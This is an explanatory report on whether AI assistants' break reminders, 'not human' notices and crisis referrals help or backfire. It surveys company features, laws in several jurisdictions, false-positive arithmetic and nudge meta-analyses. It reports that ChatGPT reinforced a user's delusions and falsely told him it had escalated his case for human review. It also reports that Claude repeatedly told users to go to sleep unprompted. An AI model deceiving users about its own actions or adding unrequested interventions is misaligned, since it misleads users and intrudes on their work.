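# Do AI assistants' check-ins and wellbeing nudges backfire?

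## What check-ins are, where they are used and what counts as backfiring

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers its users in ordinary language. Most people bring it questions and tasks. Some talk to it for hours or treat it as a friend, and a few develop emotional dependence, meaning that they rely on the chatbot for emotional needs in a way they find hard to stop or that displaces their other relationships. Companies and lawmakers have responded, mostly since 2025, with short messages that interrupt the conversation. A message may suggest a break, state that the chatbot is not a person, or give the number of a crisis line.

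Nobody knows yet whether these messages reduce the harm their designers worry about, leave it unchanged, or increase it. Few researchers have tested them in chatbots, so much of the evidence comes from gambling, phone use, security warnings and the psychology of persuasion, and it applies only partly to chatbots.

A check-in is a message from an assistant or its interface that the user did not ask for at that moment, and that prompts them to pause, reconsider, remember that the assistant is an AI, or seek help from a human. It can be a pop-up or a sentence in the middle of a reply. A lock that ends the session regardless of what the user wants is not a check-in, and neither is an answer to a user who asked whether it was time for bed. Most check-ins are nudges, a term behavioural economists use for changes in how a choice is presented that aim to alter behaviour without removing options or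 paying people.

Check-ins differ in what they require of the user. A suggestion to take a break is a small request about time. A suggestion to reconsider concerns a decision or a habit. For example, Claude's usage dashboard occasionally shows people a question about which tasks they would like to keep for themselves even where Claude is faster. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI requests no action and only supplies a fact that most users already know. A referral to human help requires the most, since the user has to leave the conversation and start another with a stranger. Designers can also combine these in one message, as California's legislature did when it wrote a reminder that suggests a break and states that the chatbot is an AI. If a combined message changes what people do, a researcher cannot tell which part was responsible without testing each separately.

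A check-in can appear as a message in the interface, such as a pop-up, or as a remark in the model's reply. Interface messages have fixed wording, and the company decides when they show. The model generates its remarks as part of the conversation, so their wording and timing vary from user to user, as with the bedtime remarks that Fortune (2026) collected from users of Claude. Interface messages are also easier to study, because a company can switch a pop-up off for a random half of its users and compare the two groups. The effect of the model's remarks is harder to isolate, since changing how it makes them may also change the rest of its replies.

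Finally, either the company or the user can schedule a check-in. Someone who schedules a reminder already wants to stop at some point, and the message only reminds them of that. Someone whose reminder is imposed by the company may not want to stop at all. So if people who schedule reminders later use their assistant less, the reminder may be the cause, but so may the resolve that led them to schedule it.

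### What OpenAI and Anthropic have deployed

On August 4, 2025, OpenAI began showing break reminders during long ChatGPT sessions. The pop-up pictured in its announcement, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), has a note that the user has been chatting for a while, the question "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI did not say how long a session must be to trigger a reminder, and it expected to keep adjusting that length. These reminders are imposed interface messages, and they are mild because a single click dismisses them.

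The reminders' stated purpose is to keep users in control of their time. OpenAI announced them soon after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. In the same post, it conceded that its 4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it announced better detection of distress. A reader could therefore see the pop-up as a convenience, like a phone's screen-time notice, or as a safety measure, and it would have to be tested quite differently for each purpose.

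It is hard to judge from usage data whether a reminder helped. OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent and that less time in the product is often a good sign, but also that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A user who stops at midnight because of a reminder and returns at seven the next morning has had a shorter session, but may or may not be better off. Counting clicks on "Keep chatting" would not settle this either.

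Eleven months later, on July 9, 2026, Anthropic took a different approach, releasing a beta feature that shows people their own patterns of use and lets them set two controls. One is a break reminder, which appears after a chosen amount of time with Claude in a day. The other is quiet hours, a weekly schedule of periods when users who open Claude first see a reminder that they set the time aside. Both are off by default. According to Anthropic's help page, *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, users can snooze or dismiss the break reminder and click "Continue" to get past the quiet-hours notice.

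Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes both controls as reminders of the user's own preferences. The feature is meant to let people decide whether the time they spend with Claude fits their goals. Anthropic developed it with advice from a programme at the MIT Media Lab, the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital and the Family Online Safety Institute. ChatGPT's reminder responds to one long session, while Claude's is based on total use over the day, so it can reach someone who has had a dozen short conversations and no long one.

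Neither announcement reports any effect of the reminders. They include no figures on how many people stopped after a reminder, and no comparison of session lengths or wellbeing with and without one. Anthropic's help page has none of these either. Expert advice is a reason to expect a sensible design, but it doesn't show what effect the reminders have. The public therefore has only descriptions of the two best-documented break reminders in general-purpose assistants and their purpose, without any results.

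### What the law requires

New York was the first American state to regulate companion chatbots, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). Its law took effect on November 5, 2025, and covers "AI companions", which remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue about the user's personal matters. Section 1702 of the General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025) requires the operator to tell the user, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, that the user is not communicating with a human. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The requirement applies to users of all ages, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

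Section 1702 does not mention stopping use of the chatbot, but the governor's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting reposted, lists the three-hourly notice under the heading "Interrupt extended use". One sentence about what the chatbot is is therefore supposed to both correct a possible false belief and shorten long sessions. It could correct the belief without shortening sessions. It could also do neither and still upset people, which is roughly what critics of "not human" notices fear for isolated users.

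California's law, SB 243, requires reminders for fewer users but requires them to say more. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and its main duties began on January 1, 2026. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a clear notice, by default, at least every three hours of continuing interaction. The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law requires no repeated notice for adults, and the operator must tell them that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human. For users of any age, the operator must have a procedure for responding to suicidal statements that includes a referral to a crisis service.

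From July 2027, operators must also report to the state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. These counts of messages sent will not show how many people called or how they fared afterwards, so they will be of little use for judging whether the referrals work.

California's three-hourly reminder will not last long. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119. According to the legislature's digest, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), it deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the reminder, and sets out new duties that begin on July 1, 2027. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that these include time limits for minors and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119*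 (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill from late June, describes usage reminders and default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change. Such a limit is not a check-in or a nudge, because the child cannot choose to carry on.

China's rule has the shortest interval for adults. On April 10, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on July 15. The Measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or research unless these involve such interaction.

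Article 18 gives providers two separate duties. For every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user, whether or not they show signs of dependence, to keep track of the time, either in the dialogue or through a pop-up or similar means. When the provider finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must also remind that user prominently, for instance by pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. The full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), puts the duties in separate sentences, and Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, also lists them separately. The English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) wrongly implies that the two-hour reminder is only for dependent users. Article 13 adds a check-in for users who show extreme emotion. The service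 must promptly produce calming content and encourage them to seek help.

Several more American states passed laws in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a survey by a firm that tracks state legislation, lists nine states besides New York and California, and all nine require some reminder that the user is talking to an AI. Hawaii followed on July 14, when its governor signed the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026). Connecticut's law took effect on October 1, 2026, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*, while Oregon's and Washington's take effect on January 1, 2027. The reminder intervals are listed below, with China's for comparison.

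| Where | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California (until SB 1119 replaces the rule), Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No repeated reminder | Every three hours |
| China | Every two hours of continuous use | The same, plus a minors' mode with optional "reality" reminders and time limits |

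The content of the required notices varies as well as the timing. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, a comparison of the three Pacific states, points out that the notices for minors in Oregon and California include a suggestion to take a break, while Washington's does not. Teenagers in Washington will, however, be told three times as often that the chatbot is an AI. Neither SB 243, which sets a three-hour interval, nor the Chinese Measures, which set a two-hour one, explain the choice.

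New York, like California, has since gone beyond requiring messages. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes a second law, signed on October 28 and in force from January 1, 2027, which prohibits a dozen companion features for users under 18, including suggestions that the chatbot is a real person or has emotions. The second law therefore bans a companion from telling a fourteen-year-old that it loves them, which the first law allowed as long as a notice contradicting the claim appeared every three hours.

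Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, call the Chinese and American rules parallel, large-scale experiments, and observed in February 2026 that nobody had tested either model at scale. "Experiment" overstates it, because when a law requires the message for every user it covers, there is no similar group without the message for comparison. Researchers could compare minors in Washington with minors in Oregon, but the states differ in other ways, and a company may well find it simpler to apply the strictest rule everywhere.

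### When a message counts as backfiring

A check-in has a benefit if it reduces the harm it was meant to reduce, no effect if that harm changes little or not at all, and backfires if it increases that harm. With any of these results, it can also have a side effect, which is a cost elsewhere, such as annoyance or lost trust. For example, if a man finds a break reminder patronising but logs off, the reminder worked and had a side effect, whereas if he stays an hour longer out of spite, it backfired.

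A check-in backfires if it makes people worse off, and simply finding that recipients are worse off than other people doesn't show this. For example, a reminder sent after three hours reaches only people who have chatted that long. They probably have more problems on average than people who chat for ten minutes, so a company that compared the two groups would find the recipients worse off even if every reminder helped a little.

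The right comparison is between the same person's outcome with the message and without it. Let Y be the amount of harm, say a score on a questionnaire about emotional dependence, where a higher score is worse. The average effect of the message is then

average effect = average of [Y(with message) − Y(without message)].

A negative number is a benefit and a positive number is a backfire. No one can observe both terms for one person, since each person either got the message that evening or did not. A randomized trial gets around this by choosing at random who gets the message. Only luck then makes the two groups differ at the start, so the difference between their average scores estimates the message's average effect.

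Whether a check-in backfires depends on which outcome is measured. A reminder that gets people to close the window succeeds if the outcome is minutes per session, but it might do nothing for loneliness, or might harm someone who has nobody else to talk to that night. New York's notice could be judged on at least two outcomes, false beliefs about the chatbot and length of use, and evidence of its effect on one doesn't establish its effect on the other.

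Even with the right Y and a good trial, an average can conceal people whom the message hurts. Suppose that a reminder lowers the harm score by 0.05 for 95% of users and raises it by 0.5 for the other 5%. Then

average effect = 0.95 × (−0.05) + 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.0475 + 0.025 = −0.0225.

The trial would show an average improvement of 0.0225. Of a thousand users, 950 would have gained slightly and 50 would each have lost ten times as much, yet the company could truthfully say that its reminder helps the average user. With gains and losses of these sizes, the average would show harm only if more than one in eleven users (about 9%) were harmed. The average would also be 0.0225 if every user improved by exactly that amount, so readers couldn't tell the two situations apart from the average alone.

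Researchers can look for the minority by comparing averages within groups that they choose beforehand, such as people who were already lonely or dependent when the trial began, but these groups may be too small to reveal the harm. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If the scores are in standard deviations, the harmed users have a d of 0.5, which is substantial. A trial with a thousand participants would contain about 50 of them, 25 in each condition. With groups that small, chance alone produces a typical error of about 0.28 in the difference, so the trial would miss the harm more often than not, even if the researchers had guessed exactly who the 50 were. The average benefit is even harder to detect. A trial would need roughly 31,000 people in each condition to have an 80% chance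 of finding a d of 0.0225. Few universities could run a trial that large, though a company with many millions of users could.

Whether check-ins backfire can be answered only for a specific harm and a specific group of people. A message can backfire among dependent users and benefit everyone else, and dependent users are presumably the ones who matter most for a safety measure. The arithmetic cannot show whether such a group exists, but there are some psychological reasons why a well-meant message might harm people or fail to reach them. Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened, so a person told that it is time to stop may carry on because of the message. Ironic rebound is the more frequent return of a thought after someone tries to suppress it, as might happen to a person who resolves not to think about the chatbot. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated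 stimulus, and by itself it would make the tenth reminder useless rather than harmful.

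## How check-ins are triggered, and what happens when they reach the wrong person

Companies use four triggers for check-ins: a clock, the length of the conversation, a classifier that looks for signs of distress, and the model's own judgement. These triggers rely on different information, so they pick out different people. Each sometimes produces a false positive, a check-in sent to someone who doesn't have the problem it was designed to address.

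### Clocks and length counts

OpenAI's pop-up, New York's three-hourly notice and China's two-hourly reminder all depend only on how long someone has used the service. Three hours of debugging a payroll program count the same as three hours with a companion character. Time on other apps doesn't count, so a person who switches chatbots every hour may never see a three-hourly notice.

Long sessions are also a doubtful sign of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent on AI chatbots. They differed from the rest in how often they used chatbots and how much their use had grown, but not in how long ago they had started or how long they spent at a sitting. The typical dependent respondent used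 chatbots several times a day and reported that use had "increased a lot", compared with several times a week and "increased a little" for the others. Milton and colleagues point out that current companion-chatbot laws instead treat long sessions as the warning sign.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers counted a difference between the groups only if its effect size exceeded 0.7, which is large, so they would have disregarded a moderate difference in session length. Respondents also decided for themselves what "dependent" meant, and many described relying on chatbots for schoolwork, code and everyday decisions. Only five of the 74 used them for companionship. On average, even the 74 disagreed with the items on existing questionnaires about AI dependence. Milton and colleagues also cite earlier research in which longer use predicted greater loneliness and emotional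 dependence. Session length may therefore still matter for the lonely companion users whom lawmakers had in mind.

For general-purpose assistants, though, the finding suggests that session length is the wrong thing to measure. Claude's optional reminder is based on the day's total use, so it does count frequent short visits, but none of the break reminders described so far compares this month's use with last month's.

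A length trigger is based on the amount of text in a conversation, not the time spent on it. It can fire early when a user pastes in a long contract, and it doesn't account for the time of day or the subject. The best justification for it is that a model may follow its instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. A long conversation is therefore a reason to check what the assistant is doing, but only weak evidence that the user is unwell.

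### Classifiers and the model's own judgement

Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a classifier (a small AI model that sorts text into categories) that scans active conversations on Claude's website for possible suicidal thoughts. When it detects them, a banner points the user to a helpline or a trained professional. The classifier also flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm, so a novelist writing a suicide scene can get the banner by design. Its advantage over a timer is that it uses what people write, but it can't detect despair in someone who writes only about work. The post gives no error rates for the classifier.

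The model itself has the fullest view of the conversation and can take account of irony or something the user mentioned an hour earlier. But Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian-language page with the standing instructions for a model released in June 2026, reminds Claude that it relies on what the user types and cannot verify it. The instructions ask Claude to watch for mental health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops, and forbid it to diagnose anyone.

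The model has especially little information about time. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the published instructions for a later model, Fable 5.1, supply the date and time in a single place. With only this information, the model may be unable to tell whether the user's latest message came after two minutes or a night's sleep.

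A company can train a model to speak up more often, but users may then find that it pushes back too much. In late 2025 Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been telling users what they wanted to hear. Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37% of them and the larger Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had not chosen the conversations because they had gone wrong, so 10% does not mean a 90% failure rate. It attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasised pushback, which in testing could feel excessive to the user. It had reduced that tendency in Opus.

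### Rare problems and false alarms

When a problem is rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it fires. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

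Take a million weekly users and the figure for attachment. Then 1,500 people have the problem and 998,500 do not. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of the first group and wrongly flags 1% of the second. Both rates are illustrative, since OpenAI's report gives neither. The result is

correct flags = 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350

false flags = 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

share of flags that are correct = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%.

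About seven in eight check-ins would go to the wrong person. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, much as a test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The check-in can still do more good than harm. If b is the average benefit to a correct recipient and c is the average harm to a wrong one, the check-in does net good when 1,350b is greater than 9,985c, or when b is more than about 7.4 times c. A pop-up that takes the wrong recipient one click to dismiss and prompts a dependent user to ring a friend would easily meet that condition. A reply suggesting to a healthy woman that she may be losing touch with reality has a much larger c and might not meet it. False alarms may also teach people to ignore later warnings, and c should include that harm.

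The share of flags that are correct depends far more here on the rate of false flags than on the rate of detection. If the detector caught all 1,500 people with the problem, that share would rise only to 13%. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others instead of 1%, with detection unchanged, the share would rise to 57%. A reminder sent to everybody, with no detector, would reach 1,500 people with the problem and 998,500 without it. For its benefits to match its harms, it would have to help each person with the problem about 666 times as much as it harmed each person without it, which is a good reason to keep universal messages mild.

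The example also assumes one decision per user. If a detector instead wrongly flagged 1% of conversations, and its errors were independent, about 40% of healthy users would get at least one false alarm in fifty conversations.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's figures are too low. In *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, he argues that its 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania is at most a tenth of the rate in the general population, and that its figure for suicidality is hard to reconcile with an annual rate of around 5%. Either the detection tools miss many cases, or most people with these conditions don't reveal them in their messages. He also considers it possible, but unlikely, that such people use ChatGPT far less. The first two explanations have very different consequences for check-ins. Suppose attachment were also ten times as common as OpenAI estimates, affecting 15,000 of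 the million users. If a detector still caught 90% of them, 58% of its flags would be correct. But if the additional people showed no sign of attachment in their messages, the detector would catch the same 1,350 people as before and miss 13,650, and still only 12% of its flags would be correct.

### The long conversation reminder

In 2025, when a chat on its consumer site grew long, Anthropic appended a block of instructions for Claude, the "long conversation reminder", to the user's message. This was a much stronger intervention than a break reminder. Fitzgerald quotes much of it in *The Long Conversation Problem*. Claude was not to open a reply by praising the user's question or idea. It was to evaluate theories critically "rather than automatically agreeing", and to give honest feedback even when the user might not want it. If someone seemed to have symptoms of mania, psychosis, dissociation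 or loss of contact with reality without knowing it, Claude was to avoid reinforcing their beliefs, share its concerns openly and perhaps suggest a professional. Because the instructions were written for Claude, users received a check-in only when Claude acted on them and told the user to reconsider or find help.

Users could read the reminder in the display of Claude's reasoning. People who thought they were working through an idea with a friendly partner saw it being told to look for flaws in the idea and for illness in them. Fitzgerald objects most to this visibility, but also to the abrupt change from warm to critical in the middle of a conversation. He complains that the reminder was triggered only by a conversation's length, not its content. It appeared several times while he was writing his criticism of it. One user he quotes said that every long conversation had turned into a discussion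 of how annoying the reminders were.

Fitzgerald also claims that the reminder made people doubt their own minds and especially harmed people with a history of mental illness. He has no data for either claim. His main remedy is to hide safety instructions from users, which would leave the change of tone in place but remove the only thing that explained it.

*The truth about long conversation reminders*, an April 2026 blog post from Codependent AI, gives a more personal account. It is credited to Mary Vale and "Simon", the companion persona she runs on Claude. Vale writes that at 3 a.m. one day in September 2025, when she was vulnerable, Claude dropped the persona, treated it as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. She found this harmful. Later that morning she explained the relationship to Claude, which agreed that it had been wrong and apologised.

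The apology is poor evidence that the warning was a mistake, since chatbots readily agree with users who insist. But an outsider cannot tell whether the warning was a false positive either. Vale is sure it was, and a clinician reading the same transcript might agree with her, or might think the instruction was meant for just such a case, a distressed person relying on a chatbot at 3 a.m. The calculation with 1,350 correct flags depended on someone being able to tell who has the problem, which is often in dispute with emotional dependence.

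Mowshowitz objects instead that such insertions damage trust and spoil the conversation for everyone in order to reach a few. If Anthropic must look for unhealthy attachment, he would prefer a separate classifier that leaves the conversation alone. He was equally critical of the instructions that came with Claude's memory feature in October 2025, which listed remarks such as "talking to you helps" as possible signs of dependency. He thinks people with a real problem probably would not put it that way. He concedes that he is assuming little would go wrong without these safeguards, and that Anthropic's staff know more than he does. His classifier would spare most users the change of tone, but because the problem is rare, it would still flag many people who don't have it.

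Some users petitioned Anthropic to remove the reminder. Codependent AI reports that the company toned it down considerably after late 2025, though the post relies on second-hand accounts. Anthropic's instructions of June 2026 still list the reminder among the messages that Claude may receive "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". They say it is meant to help Claude keep to its instructions over long conversations, and they tell Claude to follow it when relevant and otherwise continue normally. A long conversation can therefore still trigger the reminder, but whether the user notices anything depends on Claude's judgement. The same instructions state that reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as detachment from reality, which addresses one worry of people who use Claude to argue about theories.

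Outsiders cannot establish much more than that about when Claude will check on someone, because its published instructions are incomplete and change over time. Willison found that important parts remain unpublished. In September 2026, according to an automated comparison on his site, Anthropic dropped several explicit rules against encouraging dependency, including one against inviting users to keep talking.

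### Claude's bedtime remarks

In the spring of 2026, many people complained that Claude kept telling them to go to sleep. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of reports on Reddit going back months. The messages ranged from a plain "get some rest" to longer, more personal ones, and users often got more than one in a night. One user wrote that Claude tended to do this at about 8:30 in the morning, promising to pick things up again "in the morning". Sam McAllister of Anthropic replied on X that the behaviour was a "bit of a character tic", and that the company knew about it and hoped to fix it in future models.

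Nobody outside Anthropic knows the cause. Some users suspected a deliberate wellbeing feature, and others suspected a way to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks both are unlikely, because Claude does not receive information about a person's usage and Anthropic had just secured a lot of new computing capacity. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that the model was repeating what people in its training data write in similar situations. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research company, suggested that the cause could be hidden instructions, or that the model might produce farewell phrases when a conversation nears the limit on how much text it can take in at once.

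Liphardt's explanation fits the morning error well. A model that picks up the phrasing of a late-night conversation, without a reliable clock, will sometimes say good night in the morning. Derikiants's idea about the text limit would also fit. If it is right, the remarks should cluster near the end of very long conversations, whatever the hour, which Anthropic could check. McAllister's reply is evidence against a deliberate feature, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is correct.

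Giving the model an accurate clock would fix the 8:30 error but might cause a different one. *Claude doesn't know what time it is*, a forum post, reports an impression, with no known measurements behind it, that a model told that it is 2:47 a.m. becomes more likely to suggest rest. A nurse on the night shift could then be told to go to bed while she is at work, even though the model has the time right.

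Some users found the remarks about sleep thoughtful and others found them annoying, but neither reaction shows whether the remarks did harm. The hundreds of posts can't show how common either reaction was, because the number of people who received the remarks is unknown and those who took the advice and went to sleep had little reason to post. Annoyance is a side effect, whereas backfiring would mean that people slept less because of the remarks, and the reports contain no measurements of sleep. Anthropic could treat the remarks as a fault in its product without knowing whether they helped users.

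### When no one steps in

The opposite error, failing to check in on someone who needs it, produces fewer complaints because people rarely notice a message they never got. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, documented an extreme case by analysing more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. It told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. It also urged him to contact the National Security Agency.

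Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts, so software could detect the signs. This does not show how many harmless conversations the same tools would flag, which a company would need to know before acting on every flag.

When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation inside OpenAI and had marked it for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he protested, a second reply offered general remarks about chatbots' mistakes, and a third was no more helpful. Better detection would not have helped with this part of the case, because a check-in that sends someone to human help is of little use if the staff who reply don't address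 what the person reports.

A length trigger would certainly have fired for Brooks, whose transcripts are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. It would also have fired for Fitzgerald's example of a wrong recipient, an expert doing long, productive theoretical work with Claude. Both conversations are long and enthusiastic, and both build on ideas the chatbot has encouraged. Telling them apart requires judging whether the ideas are true, which a timer or length count can't do. Whether a warning would have freed Brooks sooner is unknown, and a single case can't settle it. But the case does show that staying silent can do much more harm than an irritating pop-up, and a company that counted only complaints about unwanted messages would miss that harm.

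### Timing

A check-in can also reach the right person at a bad moment. The most direct evidence here comes from *FocusBuddy* (Ouf and Hussein, 2026), which gave 20 Canadian undergraduates a fabric water bottle case with a small screen to use for up to two weeks. A virtual pet on the screen grew hungry or bored when the student failed to drink or move. The students' most common complaint, from eight of the 20, was that prompts arrived while they were concentrating, for instance in a meeting or a presentation. One student ignored two prompts while stuck on a hard problem but acted on a third that came just after solving it, and said that otherwise "I probably would have kept sitting".

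The students reported drinking more and sitting for shorter stretches, but the study had no control group, and they estimated their earlier habits only after it had ended. Ouf and Hussein also cite earlier research on interruptions, in which badly timed prompts disrupted tasks and added stress, and holding notifications until a break between tasks reduced the disruption. A benefit from better timing is plausible and fits that research, but the only evidence here that it changes what people do, rather than how much they mind the prompts, is a few students' recollections.

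An assistant can in some ways find the right moment more easily than a water bottle can, because the text often shows when a task has ended, such as when the code runs or the user says thanks. The model could hold a remark until then, unlike a pop-up on a fixed timer. It is uncertain whether this would help with emotional dependence, since a conversation with a companion may have no task to finish. Waiting is also a bad approach when someone is in danger. Mowshowitz suspects that in many cases OpenAI's improved replies to distressed users already come after some of the damage has been done.

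## How much nudges change behaviour once publication bias is removed

Even when a check-in reaches the right person at a good moment, it still has to change what that person does. Researchers have tested hundreds of nudges, mostly on food, energy use, saving and health, and the published results look encouraging. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't, which distorts the results. This is called publication bias. The average effect after correcting for it is a reasonable first guess at the effect of a break reminder that nobody has tested.

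### How selective publication inflates an average

Journals reject some studies with disappointing results, and researchers never write up others. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) explains that these unpublished studies differ systematically from the published ones, so a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, uses an unrepresentative sample.

Suppose a reminder has a true effect of d = 0.1, and a thousand research teams each test it on 100 people, half of whom get the reminder. With groups this small, chance typically moves a team's estimate up or down by about 0.2 (the standard error). An estimate has to exceed about 0.39 to be statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce it if the reminder did nothing. About 72 teams would be lucky enough to get such an estimate, and their estimates would average 0.48. If journals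 published only those, readers would see an effect almost five times too large. If the reminder had no effect, only about 25 teams would have a result to publish, but their estimates would still average 0.47.

Now suppose that journals publish all 72, plus one in ten of the other 928, whose estimates average 0.07. Then

published average = (72 × 0.48 + 93 × 0.07) / 165 ≈ 0.25,

which is still two and a half times the truth. Large trials leave far less room for this. With 5,000 people in each group the standard error is 0.02, almost every team gets a significant result, and the published average is about 0.1.

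Selection models, one family of corrections, use the published results to estimate how many others are missing. If many estimates lie just above the threshold for significance and few just below it, the analyst infers that most of the non-significant results are missing and gives more weight to the ones that were published. In the example, counting each of the 93 non-significant results ten times brings the average back to 0.1. In practice, the analyst doesn't know the right weight and has to estimate it.

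Other methods compare small studies with large ones. If the small studies report bigger effects, the analyst fits a line or curve through the results and uses it to estimate the effect in an extremely large study. This can correct too much, because small studies sometimes have bigger effects for reasons other than publication bias. For example, a researcher who talks to people in person reaches fewer of them than one who sends letters, but may well persuade a larger share.

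### The dispute over d = 0.43

In January 2022 Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of nudges that covered 447 effects from 212 publications. The average effect was d = 0.43. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts about two thirds of nudged people above the average of people who were not nudged. If nudges had no effect, it would be half. They found signs of publication bias and calculated that the average would be 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, but they based their main conclusion on 0.43.

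The bias is visible in a plot of the results. *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022) showed that in four of the six subject areas the effects stop abruptly at or just below zero, as they would if researchers had withheld unfavourable results. A few very large effects also pull the average up, so 63% of the effects lie below it.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined many selection models and small-study models, giving the most weight to those that best predicted the data. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. It was 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study with several results. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied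 three other corrections to the same data. The average effect was −0.01 with a selection model, 0.07 when they included only adequately large studies, and 0.08 with a method that fills in the apparently missing studies.

These methods may misjudge the bias if researchers also p-hack, which means adjusting an analysis until its result is significant. Repeating a whole experiment until it succeeds makes the inflation worse, but Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, show that small adjustments can reduce it when journals strongly favour significant results. An estimate pushed just over the significance threshold is smaller than most that crossed it by luck, so it lowers the published average. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have offset as much as 54% of the bias from selective publication in the Mertens data.

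Behavioural scientists Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) raised a more basic objection on their blog, Data Colada. In *Meaningless Means #1*, they argued that the original and corrected averages are all meaningless because they combine things that have nothing in common. The largest food effect in the collection, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. The most negative, −0.24, came from an online study in which people chose dinner from an imaginary menu that listed the vegetarian dishes separately. The average of those two effects, 1.42, would not help anyone planning a different food nudge.

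The bloggers' example for reminders is similar to Claude's bedtime remarks. In a trial with 46 high-school students, some received texts twice a day about going to bed on time. Overall, the texts had no detectable effect on sleep. Sleep increased by d = 1.18 among the 20 students who were white and not Hispanic, while the effect among the others was in the opposite direction but not significant. The meta-analysis included only the 1.18, which became its largest reminder effect. Mertens and colleagues told the bloggers that they had asked for the missing figures and got no reply. The original report gave the overall null result, so the selection bias arose in the meta-analysis.

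Simmons and colleagues also doubt that the corrections for publication bias work. Maier and colleagues' results imply that every financial nudge has an effect of exactly zero, including one that enrols drivers in a type of car insurance unless they object. Simmons and colleagues find it easier to believe that the statistical method is wrong.

In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier's group agreed that nudges differ greatly and said they had pooled them only because Mertens and colleagues had. In hindsight, they would have called their paper "No Overall Evidence", because the data were about equally likely whether or not nudges had an effect on average.

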